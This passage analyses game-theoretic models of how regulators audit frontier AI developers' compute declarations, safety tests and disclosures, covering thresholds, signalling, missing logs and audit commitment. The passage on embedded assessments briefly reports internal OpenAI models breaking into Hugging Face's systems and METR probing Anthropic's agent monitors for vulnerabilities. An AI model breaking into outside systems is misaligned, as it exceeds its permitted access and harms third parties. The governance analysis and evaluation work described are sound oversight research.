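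In this equilibrium, almost every audited developer is hiding something, and four in five audits succeed. In the two-report game, nine in ten audits find nothing. The difference comes from the form of the report, so an agency's success rate is a poor measure of its skill unless one also knows what developers were allowed to declare.

The smallest run has 0.5 units and declares 0.375, so no type declares less than that, and no type declares more than 1.375. With a fixed audit cost, the regulator would respond to a report outside this range in the same way whichever type it believed had sent it, as long as that belief stayed within the known range of runs. Anyone who declares less than 0.375 is hiding more than 0.125, so an audit is worthwhile, and anyone who declares more than 1.375 is hiding too little to justify one.

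The regulator's beliefs matter more if it varies its effort. The highest report is then 1.4375. If the regulator took a slightly higher report at face value, it would not audit. The largest developer would then have sent that report instead, and the equilibrium would not hold. Kotsogiannis and Serfes therefore assume that an unexpectedly high report comes from the highest type and an unexpectedly low one from the lowest. Equilibrium refinements address whether a regulator should be suspicious of a developer that declares more than expected.

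### When the duty starts at a threshold

European duties for models with systemic risk start all at once at 10^25 FLOP rather than rising steadily with compute. Suppose that crossing this threshold, set at one unit of compute, costs the developer 20, and that compute beyond it adds no further regulatory cost. A developer with 1.05 units can save the full 20 by hiding 0.05. A developer with 0.9 units gains nothing by hiding compute, and one with 3 units would have to hide two-thirds of its run to save the same 20.

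The fine therefore has to reflect the duty that the developer avoided, however few operations it hid. A fine of 50 for each hidden unit puts a developer just above the threshold at very little risk. Even if it were sure of an audit, it would expect to lose 40(y − 1), which is less than 20 for every run below 1.5 units. European fines are capped by turnover, not by the size of the understatement, so the law allows a fine based on the avoided duty.

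If the fine is fixed at 50 and the harm from each developer that escapes its duties is fixed at 100, all that matters is which side of the threshold a developer is on, and the game reduces to the one with two reports. The constant gap and the smoothly falling audit rate both disappear. If enough developers are above the threshold, the regulator again audits half of the declarations below it, and one in eight of those declarations is false.

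As long as a big lie is no easier to expose than a small one, false declarations end up spread over the permitted range in proportion to honest ones. If they all sat just under the threshold, more than one in eight of the declarations there would probably be false, the regulator would audit all of them, and developers would start declaring 0.8 instead of 0.99. If the regulator audited only declarations between 0.9 and 1, developers who lie would declare 0.89. Taxpayers respond to cut-offs in a similar way. *Optimal Tax Enforcement* (McCubbin, 2004) describes a scheme that audits everyone who declares less than a certain income and nobody else, under which all taxpayers who earn more than the cut-off declare exactly that amount.

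Congestion, where each false report makes the others safer, occurs here too, and with only a few developers it can produce more than one outcome. *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1984) studies two taxpayers, two levels of tax and an agency that has the budget for one audit. In terms of the example, suppose that each of two developers is above the threshold with probability 0.2, and that the regulator always uses its single audit on a developer that declares a run below the threshold. If the other developer would report honestly, a developer that hides a large run faces a 60 per cent chance of an audit, because the other might declare a large run and leave it as the only candidate. If the other would hide too, the chance is 50 per cent. The expected loss from hiding is 24 in the first case and 20 in the second. At a burden of 22, each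 developer therefore does best to copy the other, so the same audit plan can lead both to report honestly or both to hide. With so few frontier developers, their expectations about each other could affect compliance as much as the fine does.

### When nobody can measure compute exactly

Small lies are harder to expose than large ones. Suppose an audit estimates compute with a standard error of 20 per cent (an invented figure), and the regulator imposes a fine only when the estimate is at least 1.39 times the threshold. A developer exactly at the threshold then has a 5 per cent risk of a wrongful fine. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the probability of detection rises with the true size of the run.

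| True compute | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 12% |
| 1.2 | 23% |
| 1.3 | 37% |
| 1.5 | 65% |
| 2.0 | 97% |

A developer that knows it will be audited is deterred only if the probability of detection is at least 20/50 = 0.4. For runs of up to 1.32 units the probability is lower than that, so no audit rate can deter their developers from declaring less than one unit. If the regulator audits half of the time, such under-reporting is profitable for runs of up to 1.64 units. With a standard error of 35 per cent, which is closer to the factor of 2 by which honest estimates can differ, the two limits rise to 1.63 and 2.39 units. The incentive to under-report is therefore strongest just above the threshold.

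Below the first limit, more audits cannot help, but better measurement or a lower standard of proof can. A lower standard would mean wrongly fining more honest developers. If the regulator accepted a 20 per cent risk of wrongly fining a developer at the threshold, the first limit would fall from 1.32 to 1.12 units. A legislature could also set the threshold below the level it cares about. To deter false reports about every run above one unit, it would have to set the threshold at about 0.76, assuming the regulator audited every run and kept the original standard of proof. Smaller developers would then bear duties meant for larger ones.

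Declarations may therefore cluster just under the threshold, but a cluster is weak evidence of lying. A developer may legally stop a run at 0.99 units to avoid the duties, and from outside, its declaration looks the same as that of a developer that used 1.2 units and declared 0.99.

Honest mistakes also make lies harder to identify in the smooth model. The developer that used 1.0 units and declared 0.875 left a gap of 0.125. If developers misjudge their own compute with a standard deviation of 0.1, a gap of that size is only about 2.2 times as likely from a developer that aimed for it as from one that tried to be accurate, even if an audit establishes the true figure exactly. If one developer in five is strategic, the probability that this one was is about 35 per cent. The model predicts small lies, which are the hardest to tell from mistakes, because an audit costs little compared with the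 harm it can avert.

Caballé and Panadés add such mistakes to an equilibrium model in which taxpayers choose what to declare and the auditor chooses how intensively to investigate. The form that reaches the agency contains a random error, so it no longer reveals true income. Audits still become less intensive as reported income rises, but only if the standard deviation of the errors is more than half that of income. With smaller errors, a high report suggests a high earner who is hiding a lot, so the auditor would want to investigate high reports more intensively. Taxpayers would then want to report ever lower incomes, and the linear equilibrium in the paper breaks down.

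Training runs as a whole probably fail this condition. The compute used in known runs above the European threshold already varies by a factor of about fifty, far more than the honest error in measuring any one run. The condition is more plausible within a narrow class, such as developers with clusters of similar size. A regulator should therefore be wary of using the simple model to justify auditing high declarations less across the whole industry.

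Larger errors also lead taxpayers in this model to declare more, to avoid the heavy audits that follow an accidentally low report. This does not justify making compute rules vague, because a developer facing a vague rule can choose the counting method that gives the lowest figure, whereas the taxpayers cannot control their errors.

### When compute is a poor guide to risk

So far, every unit of hidden compute has done the same harm. Suppose instead that each hidden unit does harm of 1,000 at one developer in ten and none at the other nine. The average is still 100 per unit, so if the regulator cannot tell the developers apart, the equilibrium with a smooth burden and fixed audit cost does not change. The regulator can still infer how much compute each developer used, but nine in ten of the under-reports it exposes are harmless, and its expected loss from harm and audits is 12.5 per developer.

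If a capability test identifies the dangerous runs before anyone reports, and both sides know the result, the regulator can ignore the harmless developers and concentrate on the rest, who can hide only 0.0125 units each. The expected loss falls to 1.25 per developer, but the harmless developers' compute figures become worthless because nobody checks them. Real tests are much less reliable than this one, but the calculation suggests that knowing which runs are dangerous may be more useful than measuring all of them precisely.

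The link between compute and risk also changes over time. If better training methods tripled the harm that each unit of compute could do, the regulator should tolerate a gap of only about 0.04 units. A regulator that still assumed a harm of 100 per unit would audit as before, and developers would still hide 0.125 units, but each under-report it missed would cause harm of 37.5 instead of 12.5. A developer can also use the better methods to train an equally dangerous model with less compute and truthfully declare the lower figure. An audit of its compute would then find nothing wrong.

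## Costly signals, voluntary disclosure and missing evidence

So far, the developer has only made a claim in its report, and a violator can make the same claim just as easily. A compliant developer may want to offer something stronger. It could send a costly signal, a step that a violator would be unwilling to copy, such as letting outsiders work in its offices. It could also hand over verifiable evidence, such as complete training logs that nobody could have altered afterwards.

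The developer also needs a reason to prove its compliance. It has none in the basic example, but it does in the earlier variant where the developer loses 5 from every audit. In that variant, the regulator audits 44 per cent of reports of compliance, so compliant developers lose 2.2 each on average. They would avoid that loss if they could prove their compliance for free.

### When a costly act is informative

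The standard model of costly signals, from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), has workers who produce either 1 or 2 and an employer who cannot tell them apart. Education adds nothing to output in this example, but y units of it cost a less productive worker y and a more productive one only y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers would gain 1 in pay at a cost of y*, so they don't get the education if y* is above 1. More productive workers would gain the same amount at a cost of y*/2, so they do get it if y* is below 2. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups and confirms the employer's belief that workers with at least y* units are more productive.

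This works only because education costs the less productive workers more, which Spence calls a critical assumption. If it cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Economists now call this the single-crossing condition, because it makes the indifference curves of the two groups cross only once. For a developer that can do more or less of some costly act s, it is

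$$C'_{\text{violating}}(s)>C'_{\text{compliant}}(s)$$

where C is the cost of the act and C′ the cost of a little more of it. Every extra unit must cost a violator more.

To separate the two types of developer, an act must cost a violator much more than a compliant developer, because the two don't gain the same amount from looking compliant. A violator that escapes an audit saves the burden of 20, while a compliant developer saves at most 5, the cost of the audit. The act must therefore cost a violator at least 20 and a compliant developer no more than 5. If it costs a compliant developer between 2.2 and 5, the developer performs it only because the regulator would audit anyone who didn't, and would be better off if the act were impossible. The productive workers in Spence can end up in the same position, because they bear the cost of every increase in y*.

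A donation to safety research fails this test. It costs both types the same, and the violator gains more from being trusted, so violators would be the most eager to donate. A long and careful safety document used to be a better signal, because a developer that had done the work could write it more easily. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) shows how AI can weaken such a signal. If AI assistance takes little effort to use but carries a membership fee, the less able sender may adopt it first because it has more effort to save. The effort it needs then falls towards what the more able sender needs, and the result can be an equilibrium in which both send the same document.

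A public promise could work better in principle, because only a developer that breaks it expects to lose anything. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses such promises, which it calls "tying hands", as a way for the United States to reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The loss from a broken promise has to exceed the gain from breaking it, or an aggressive state will promise restraint and wait for a chance to break its word. If a developer's broken promise came to light one time in ten, the damage to its reputation would have to be at least 200 for the expected loss to offset a burden of 20. Patell and Guest add that a state's intentions can change with its leaders. A company's can too, so a promise that was sincere when training began may not reflect the intentions of those in charge when it ends.

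### Letting outsiders in

Outside access has become a real option in 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes arrangements in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. In March, an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which internal models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such assessments.

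Every host loses staff time and may reveal trade secrets to visitors, and a violator also risks discovery. Let the cost common to all hosts be 2, and let g be the chance that the visit exposes a violation. A violator that invites evaluators then expects to lose 2 + 50g, which is at least 20 if g is 0.36 or more. The regulator's own audits already expose a hiding violator about 36 per cent of the time (0.44 × 0.8), so a visit separates the types only if it is about as likely to expose a violation as the audits it replaces.

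Neither of the first two visits was designed for that purpose. A three-week test of agent monitoring would probably not have caught a developer that had skipped a required safety test during training. At OpenAI, the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Charnock and colleagues recommend three measures that should each raise g: continuous assessments, access to whatever evaluators request unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse, and reports over which the evaluators keep editorial control.

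Charnock and colleagues also suggest clear rules on publication and redaction for developers who may fear the discovery of improprieties. Such rules need care, because this fear is the only part of the cost of hosting evaluators that is higher for violators. If a contract removed it, hosting would be as attractive to a violator as to a compliant developer. Evaluators must also keep searching even when they expect to find nothing, since in a separating equilibrium only compliant developers invite them.

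### Systems that are easier to explain

A developer can also build systems that are easier to inspect. In the model by Lambin and Raizonville, the firm chooses how explainable to make its algorithm, x, and how much effort to put into avoiding misconduct, which determines the probability r that it complies. In the notation of the running example, it minimises

$$E(x)+K(x,r)+(1-r)\,a\,d(x)\,F$$

Here E is the cost of moving explainability away from its natural level, and K is the cost of complying, which is lower if the firm understands its own algorithm. The last term is the expected fine. The detection probability d(x) may rise with explainability, because it also helps auditors understand the algorithm. Each extra audit costs the regulator more than the last.

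Suppose first that the regulator cannot see x before an audit. The firm makes its algorithm more explainable than it would without regulation if the saving on compliance exceeds the increase in expected fines:

$$-K_x>(1-r)\,a\,F\,d'(x)$$

If explainability doesn't help auditors, the firm always invests in it. If it helps them a lot and hardly reduces the cost of compliance, the firm deliberately makes its algorithm more opaque. If auditors cannot detect anything at the natural level of explainability, the firm invests in neither explainability nor compliance, and the regulator doesn't audit.

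When the firm has to disclose its explainability, x, it can become a signal. Explainability lowers the firm's compliance costs, so the regulator expects better compliance and audits less. Unlike education in Spence's model, which leaves a worker's productivity unchanged, investment in explainability changes the firm's later behaviour. But explainability also makes audits more likely to succeed, which can lead the regulator to audit more. Lambin and Raizonville call this regulatory opportunism. It outweighs the signalling effect when the fine is small and explainability greatly improves audits without making compliance much cheaper. Disclosure then reduces both explainability and compliance.

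Detailed training records may be close to this bad case. They make a violation much easier to prove, but they don't shorten a month-long safety test. The opportunism also depends on each additional step of compliance being more burdensome than the last, so that firms respond only weakly to better audits. In the running example the burden is constant, and raising the detection probability from 0.8 to 1 would lower the audit rate in the inspection game from 50 to 40 per cent. Where opportunism is a danger, Lambin and Raizonville suggest that legislators give the regulator an objective that doesn't depend on how easily its audits succeed. A minimum standard of explainability is another option.

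### Capital staked on a safety claim

Developers could also bet money on their claims. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, propose that a provider pay an entry fee and choose a licence from a menu. The licence sets how much the provider may earn, up to a cap, depending on how its model performs in the regulator's tests. The menu must include at least one licence that earns more than the fee on average for a compliant model, and none that does so for a non-compliant one.

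With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the simplest licence pays 250 if the model passes a test and nothing otherwise. The test must pass non-compliant models at most 15/250 = 6 per cent of the time. A compliant model that passes half of the time would earn 125 on average, before the fee. Everyone pays the same fee, so the single-crossing condition holds only because compliant and non-compliant models get different test results. A risk-averse provider that is unsure of its model would choose a licence whose payment rises gradually with the weight of the evidence, up to the cap.

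Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists exactly when the set of non-compliant test distributions is closed and convex. Convexity means that any mixture of two non-compliant models is also non-compliant. For example, a rule might require a model to refuse between 30 and 70 per cent of a set of borderline requests. A model that refuses 10 per cent and one that refuses 90 per cent both break this rule, but a provider that picks one of them at random for each request refuses 50 per cent and passes without improving either. A rule that sets only a minimum average score doesn't have this weakness, because a mixture of two models that score too low also scores too low.

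In an experiment with photographs of birds, 95 per cent of waterbirds in the training data appeared against water, so a carelessly trained model could classify the background instead of the bird. With the fee and cap above, a model trained to resist this shortcut reached the cap of 250, while an ordinary model did not recover the fee of 15. However, the regulator defined non-compliance using an ordinary model of the same kind, so it knew in advance what a violation would look like, which would rarely be the case in practice.

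The scheme suits claims about behaviour, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but not claims about training history, which a model's answers may not reveal. The fee could also be very large. If a model could earn €20 billion and 5 per cent of non-compliant models would pass, the fee would have to be at least €1 billion.

### Why silence should give a developer away

A log or test record that nobody can forge is credible without a fee. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that the possibility of producing such evidence can force everyone to produce it. Suppose developers have had 0, 1, 2 or 3 serious incidents during training, all equally likely, and each can prove its own number. If all stayed silent, the regulator would expect an average of 1.5 incidents per developer. Developers with 0 or 1 would do better to show their records. The average among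 those still silent would then be 2.5, so developers with 2 would show theirs as well. Only developers with 3 would have no reason to disclose, and the regulator could infer their number from their silence. Economists call this unravelling.

The argument rests on several premises, most of which are doubtful for training runs. The evidence must be impossible to fake, so a log qualifies only if its contents were fixed at the time, for example by giving a third party a digital fingerprint of the file. Every developer must also want to move the regulator's estimate in the same known direction. That is plausible for incidents but less so for compute, because a developer may want investors to think its run was large and the regulator to think it was small.

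Full disclosure also requires that developers lose nothing by showing the evidence. If the records contain trade secrets, and revealing them harms a developer as much as raising the regulator's estimate by 0.8 of an incident would, developers with 0 or 1 incidents still come forward, but those with 2 or 3 stay silent. A developer with a fairly good record may therefore have an innocent reason to say nothing.

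The regulator must also draw the right conclusion from silence, and developers must expect it to. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender learned a number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. If unravelling were complete, only senders with a 1 would stay silent, and receivers would guess 1 after every silence.

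In a disclosure experiment, senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been shown, at least without repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on what they believed receivers would do, and those beliefs were accurate on average. A regulator with a handful of developers gets little of the feedback that might correct its guesses. It would have to audit some of the developers that did not disclose to find out what they had withheld.

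### When the logs may not exist

Unravelling also requires that every developer have the evidence and that the regulator know this. Ronald Dye dropped that premise in a 1985 model. As Antić and Pei (2026) summarise it in *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations*, the sender, here the developer, has either one piece of evidence or none. A developer with bad evidence can therefore stay silent, and the regulator cannot distinguish it from a developer with no evidence. If records of the incidents above existed in only half of cases, developers with records of 2 or 3 incidents would conceal them, and the regulator would expect about 1.8 incidents from a silent developer. If records existed in 90 per cent of cases, only developers with records of 3 incidents would conceal them.

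The same reasoning applies to logs that prove compliance. Suppose a share e of compliant developers have complete logs and show them, while violators claim compliance and show none. A developer that claims compliance without logs is then violating with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-e)}$$

With a prior of 0.2 and logs available in 90 per cent of cases, this posterior probability is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.08), or 0.71. It falls to 0.33 if logs are available in 50 per cent of cases and rises to 1 if they are always available.

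A regulator that ignores missing logs can skip an audit it should carry out. Suppose the prior is 5 per cent and logs exist in 90 per cent of cases. The regulator would leave the probability at 5 per cent, below the 12.5 per cent threshold for an audit, when the missing logs should raise it to 34 per cent.

Not all violators will stay silent if silence can lead to an audit. With the basic payoffs, the regulator again audits half of the unproven reports of compliance, and violators hide just often enough that one in eight of these reports is false. The share of violators that hide is therefore (4/7)(1 − e).

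| Compliant developers with complete logs | Probability of a violation if every violator hides | Violators who hide in equilibrium | Audits, share of all developers | Regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 57% | 46% | 11.4 |
| 50% | 33% | 29% | 23% | 5.7 |
| 90% | 71% | 6% | 5% | 1.1 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

In the last row every violator confesses, so a refusal to show logs would be an off-equilibrium event.

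These figures strongly support a duty to keep records, because it ensures that honest developers have something to show. Violators who show nothing then have fewer honest developers to hide among. Whether violators keep logs makes no difference here, because they would not show them. The duty should therefore cover the facts that are hardest to check from outside, such as safety tests and incidents. Developers should have to keep the records for at least as long as they can be fined, or they could lawfully delete their logs before an investigation begins.

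Treating missing logs as proof of guilt would be a mistake as long as some honest developers lose theirs. If 90 per cent of compliant developers had complete logs, two in seven of the developers without them would be compliant, even if every violator hid its logs. A regulator could instead penalise the missing records themselves, without accusing the developer of a violation. A fine of 20 on any developer that claims compliance without complete logs would make hiding no better than confessing for a violator, even without an audit. However, the 10 per cent of compliant developers without complete logs would also pay the fine, and if it were any higher, they would do better to confess to violations they did not commit.

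### Showing only some of the tests

A developer may run dozens of tests on a model and publish only those that went well. Suppose a compliant developer's model passes a given test 90 per cent of the time and a violator's passes 30 per cent of the time (both rates are invented). If the regulator picks one test in advance and the model passes, the probability of a violation falls from 20 to 7.7 per cent, and an audit is no longer worth its cost. If the developer instead secretly runs five independent tests and shows one pass, the probability falls only to 17 per cent, because a violator will get at least one pass 83 per cent of the time. Three secret tests are enough to make an audit worthwhile again.

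The number of tests therefore matters as much as the result the developer shows. If the regulator knows that the developer ran five tests and showed one, it can ask about the other four, and unravelling puts pressure on the developer to show them all. If it doesn't know, it can't tell whether a developer that shows one good result ran one test or fifty.

More evidence can even make disclosure more selective. Antić and Pei study a chain of people who each receive a new signal about the same fact, plus whatever the previous person chose to pass on. Each wants the next person to be optimistic, and messages sometimes get lost. As messages become more reliable, people pass on only the most favourable kind of signal and conceal the rest, at least in equilibria that pass the paper's plausibility tests. The opposite happens in Dye's model, because a sender that shows its only piece of evidence has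 nothing left to hide. In the chain, each good signal revealed also suggests that someone left out another run of bad ones. Antić and Pei have parents and managers in mind, but test results also pass through several layers of a company before they reach a regulator.

A developer can also choose between two honest tests that measure different things. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tests run before a developer adds safeguards to a model from tests run afterwards. The first measure what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards, and the second measure how well it refuses harmful requests. A model with dangerous abilities and strong refusals may be safe behind a company's own interface but not if anyone can download it. If a model refuses badly but has no dangerous abilities, it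 may be safe for now, though its developer will need better safeguards for more capable successors.

Bowen and colleagues found that, as of early 2025, companies rarely reported test results from both before and after safety mitigations. OpenAI did so for its o1 model. Google published only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic's reports on Claude 3 and 3.5 covered only versions with few refusals. Meta publicly described its chemical, biological and nuclear tests of Llama 3.1 in a single sentence, which did not make clear which version it had tested.

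Their own tests of four models from 2024 show how much the choice can matter. They estimated the models' dangerous knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which models seldom refuse to answer. They then rewrote these as open requests and kept the 39 that a filter classified as unsafe.

| Model | Accuracy on dangerous chemistry | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
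| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

The first column puts o1 level with GPT-4o, while the second puts it level with Claude and Gemini. If o1's developer could choose which column to publish, it would presumably choose the second. The exact rates are uncertain because 10 to 15 per cent of 39 requests is only four to six answers, and because Bowen and colleagues had to infer what the models knew without access to versions that lacked safeguards. They recommend that developers use standard methods and report both results to approved government bodies. A regulator that knows both tests exist can then treat a missing result as a bad sign.

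Comparing a developer's documents can expose some omissions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively in model cards, which describe a model's properties and limits. It argues that selective disclosure is harder to sustain if the model card, acceptable-use policy and licence must agree. But this comparison, like that of two declared compute figures, tests only whether the developer's statements are consistent with each other.

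Selective reporting also affects the promises an auditor would judge a developer by. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of frontier developers' safety frameworks, the documents that set out when a model is too dangerous to train or release. Under a strict standard, the developers' own accounts of the revisions did not properly identify 64 per cent of the material changes. Under a lenient standard that gives credit for vague mentions, the figure was 30 per cent. An AI model did the initial coding and Zhu individually checked about a third of it, so the figures depend on many small judgements.

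Developers failed to identify 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. A weakening change was therefore only about 1.35 times as likely to go unannounced as a strengthening one, so an omission is weak evidence that the developer had something to hide. Careless drafting could explain many of these omissions. Developers that listed more individual changes left fewer out, but Zhu could not show that the style of the account made a difference. Zhu recommends that developers list every changed commitment. European and Californian rules do not require this, though they already impose duties on developers that revise their frameworks. If developers also filed a list of safety tests before running them, the regulator would know how many results to expect.

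## Committing to audits in advance

In the game of reports and audits, the regulator audits half of all reports of compliance, and most violators still hide. If the regulator committed to its audits before the reports arrived, almost the same number of audits would end the hiding. Suppose it must audit slightly more than half of all reports of compliance, regardless of whether it believes them. A violator then expects to lose slightly more than 20 by hiding and exactly 20 by confessing, so every violator confesses.

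Once the reports are in, the regulator has a reason to break its commitment. Every report of compliance is now true, so each audit costs 10 and finds nothing. With ten developers, eight of them compliant on average, the regulator could save about 40 by cancelling its audits. If developers expect it to cancel them, violators go back to hiding their violations, and the outcome is again the equilibrium without commitment.

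### What a binding rule is worth

Earlier sections measured the regulator's results as losses from harm and audits. This section measures them as payoffs, where each violation that a developer discloses or an audit exposes is worth H = 100. With one developer in five violating, the highest possible payoff is 20 per developer.

| | Loss without commitment | Loss with commitment | Payoff without commitment | Payoff with commitment |
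|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | 11.4 | 4.0 | 8.6 | 16.0 |
| Flag (90% and 5%) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Flag with free disguise | 13.7 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 18.7 |

In each row, the regulator uses practically the same audit rates with and without commitment, and only the violators behave differently.

A binding rule removes 65 per cent of the loss with or without the flag. But the flag leaves so little loss that this saving is worth only 0.4 per developer, compared with 7.4 without it. Good evidence therefore nearly replaces commitment in this example, provided developers can't fool the sensor. The last row shows that if they can disguise a violation for free, commitment is worth more than it is with no flag.

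Auditing half of all honest developers also costs an average of 5 per honest developer, so if fewer than about 4.8 per cent of developers violate, the regulator does better to accept the harm than to commit to the rule. At a prior of 10 per cent, a regulator with neither commitment nor a flag never audits, and commitment reduces its loss from 10 to 4.5.

### Inspector leadership

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats the inspector as a leader that announces and commits to a strategy before the other side responds. Maschler (1966) showed that the leader should announce essentially the same random schedule it would have used anyway, and that the other side then acts legally as long as inspections remain.

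Dresher's game with one inspection and two periods shows why. Suppose the inspector loses 1 from a successful violation and 0.5 from a caught one, since a caught violation still means that deterrence has failed. By von Stengel's formulas, the inspector loses 0.67 on average without commitment and 0.33 with it. In both cases, it inspects in the first period with probability 1/3. Under commitment, the state acts legally in the first period and violates in the second only if the inspector has already used its inspection. The state gains 1/3 on average either way. If the two sides' interests were exactly opposed, so that the inspector gained whatever a caught state lost, commitment would add nothing.

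In the inspection game between developer and regulator, committing to an audit rate in advance reduces the violation rate from 12.5 per cent to zero and the regulator's loss from 12.5 to 5. Commitment also ends the penalty paradox. If the fine doubles, the regulator can announce half as many audits and still deter every violation, so its loss falls to 2.5.

To apply the theory, the inspector needs a randomising device whose odds outsiders can check, such as the roulette wheel Maschler imagined. In the theory, the inspected state violates once the visits run out, so promising a fixed number of inspections per year works poorly if developers can count them. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead fix an overall frequency and use a public random draw.

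Real inspections can also raise false alarms. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, argue that announcing the inspection procedure in advance still leads to legal behaviour even then, under assumptions they consider reasonable. Any alarm would then be false, because the inspected party would have complied.

### Which reports to audit

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) studies a similar problem in financial contracts. A firm can see the return on its project, but an investor can learn it only at a cost. Before the project begins, the two agree on what the firm will pay and when the investor will verify the return.

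When the firm's report is not verified, the payment must be fixed, because the firm would otherwise report whichever return let it pay least. The best contract of this kind therefore looks like ordinary debt. The firm pays the fixed sum if it does well, and goes through a costly check, similar to bankruptcy, only if it reports doing badly. The regulator in the running example likewise audits only reports of compliance.

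Townsend also shows that the parties can do better by verifying at random. If a lying firm would lose everything when checked, a guaranteed check deters lying more than necessary, and checking less often saves money. In the running example, auditing every report of compliance would also make all violators confess, but it would cost 8 per developer instead of 4.

In 1989 Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png found that random audits are optimal under very general conditions, and that the auditor should reward people whose reports turn out to be true. Rewards work less well when audits can miss violations, because some liars are rewarded too. But the effect is small in the example. If the regulator paid 5 to every developer that an audit cleared, it would need to audit 51.3 per cent of compliance reports instead of 50 per cent.

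In Townsend's model, a firm and an investor sign their contract voluntarily and before either knows the outcome, and verification never fails. A licence that a developer accepts before a training run begins would come closest to this. Once the run is over, a violator has no reason to agree to audits.

### Lower penalties for developers that come forward

A regulator that can commit to an audit rate can also choose how to treat developers that confess. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, argue that the penalty for someone who reports a violation should equal the penalty they would expect on average if they kept quiet. Deterrence then stays the same, but violators come forward and the authority no longer spends money examining them. Risk-averse violators also benefit, because they face a certain penalty instead of a gamble.

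*Audits as Signals* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a 10 per cent chance of detection. The expected fine is $100, so a violator prefers to report itself if doing so costs $99. In the running example, a violator loses 50 if exposed and 20 if it confesses. This 60 per cent discount is just enough to induce confession when the regulator audits half of the reports of compliance.

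A larger discount would allow fewer audits, but it could encourage violations. Suppose the regulator halved its audit rate to 25 per cent and reduced the loss from confessing to 10. Violators would still confess, but a developer still deciding whether to comply would break the rule, because complying would cost 20 and it would lose only 10 by violating and confessing. Leniency towards past violations is therefore safest when developers do not expect it to continue, which is hard to arrange because they constantly train new models.

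The discount also has a limit, because the regulator cannot waive the repairs that prevent the harm. If repairs alone cost 20 and hiding cost 10 on average, violators would not come forward even with a full pardon.

Kaplow and Shavell assume that the authority carries out the examinations it has promised, even though everyone it examines under their optimal scheme is innocent. Mistakes in these examinations increase the advantage of self-reporting, because the authority needs more examinations to deter violations and so saves more when a violator confesses. This saving can disappear when enforcement means monitoring everyone at once. For instance, a power meter on a data centre costs the same whether or not the owner confesses.

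Many violators don't report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the penalty discount for self-reporting is often too small given the chance of being caught, that people underestimate this chance, and that some know their own violation is especially hard to detect. The last reason probably applies to some developers. A developer that skipped a safety test and left no record of it is much less likely to be caught than one that hid a large training run, so a discount large enough for the average violator will not persuade it to report.

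### Quotas, budgets and public draws

The most direct way to bind a regulator is to write an audit rate into law. A statutory quota prevents the agency from cancelling audits, but an agency that expects to find nothing can still save money by auditing badly. If its audits detected violations only 40 per cent of the time, a violator would lose 10 on average by hiding, and auditing half of all reports would deter nobody. A law setting a quota for training runs would therefore have to specify what an audit includes, such as access to original logs and interviews with engineers, and someone outside the agency would have to check a sample of its audits.

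An earmarked budget that the agency can spend only on audits, and loses if it doesn't spend, removes the incentive to save money by cancelling them. Whether violators confess can then depend on the size of the budget. If eight of ten developers comply, money for four audits covers half of the reports of compliance when both violators confess. When both hide, there are ten such reports and the audit rate is only 40 per cent, so violators do better by hiding. Money for five audits rules out this second outcome, because it covers half of the reports even if both hide.

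In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) assume that the auditor commits to a probability of auditing each kind of report, and that the people reporting then settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the auditor. The auditor can't rely on people to tell the truth when they are indifferent between lying and honesty, so it has to audit slightly more often than the rate that makes them indifferent. As a result, sometimes no auditing rule is exactly optimal, but the auditor can get as close to optimal as it likes. Higher penalties and cheaper audits never hurt an auditor that commits in this way.

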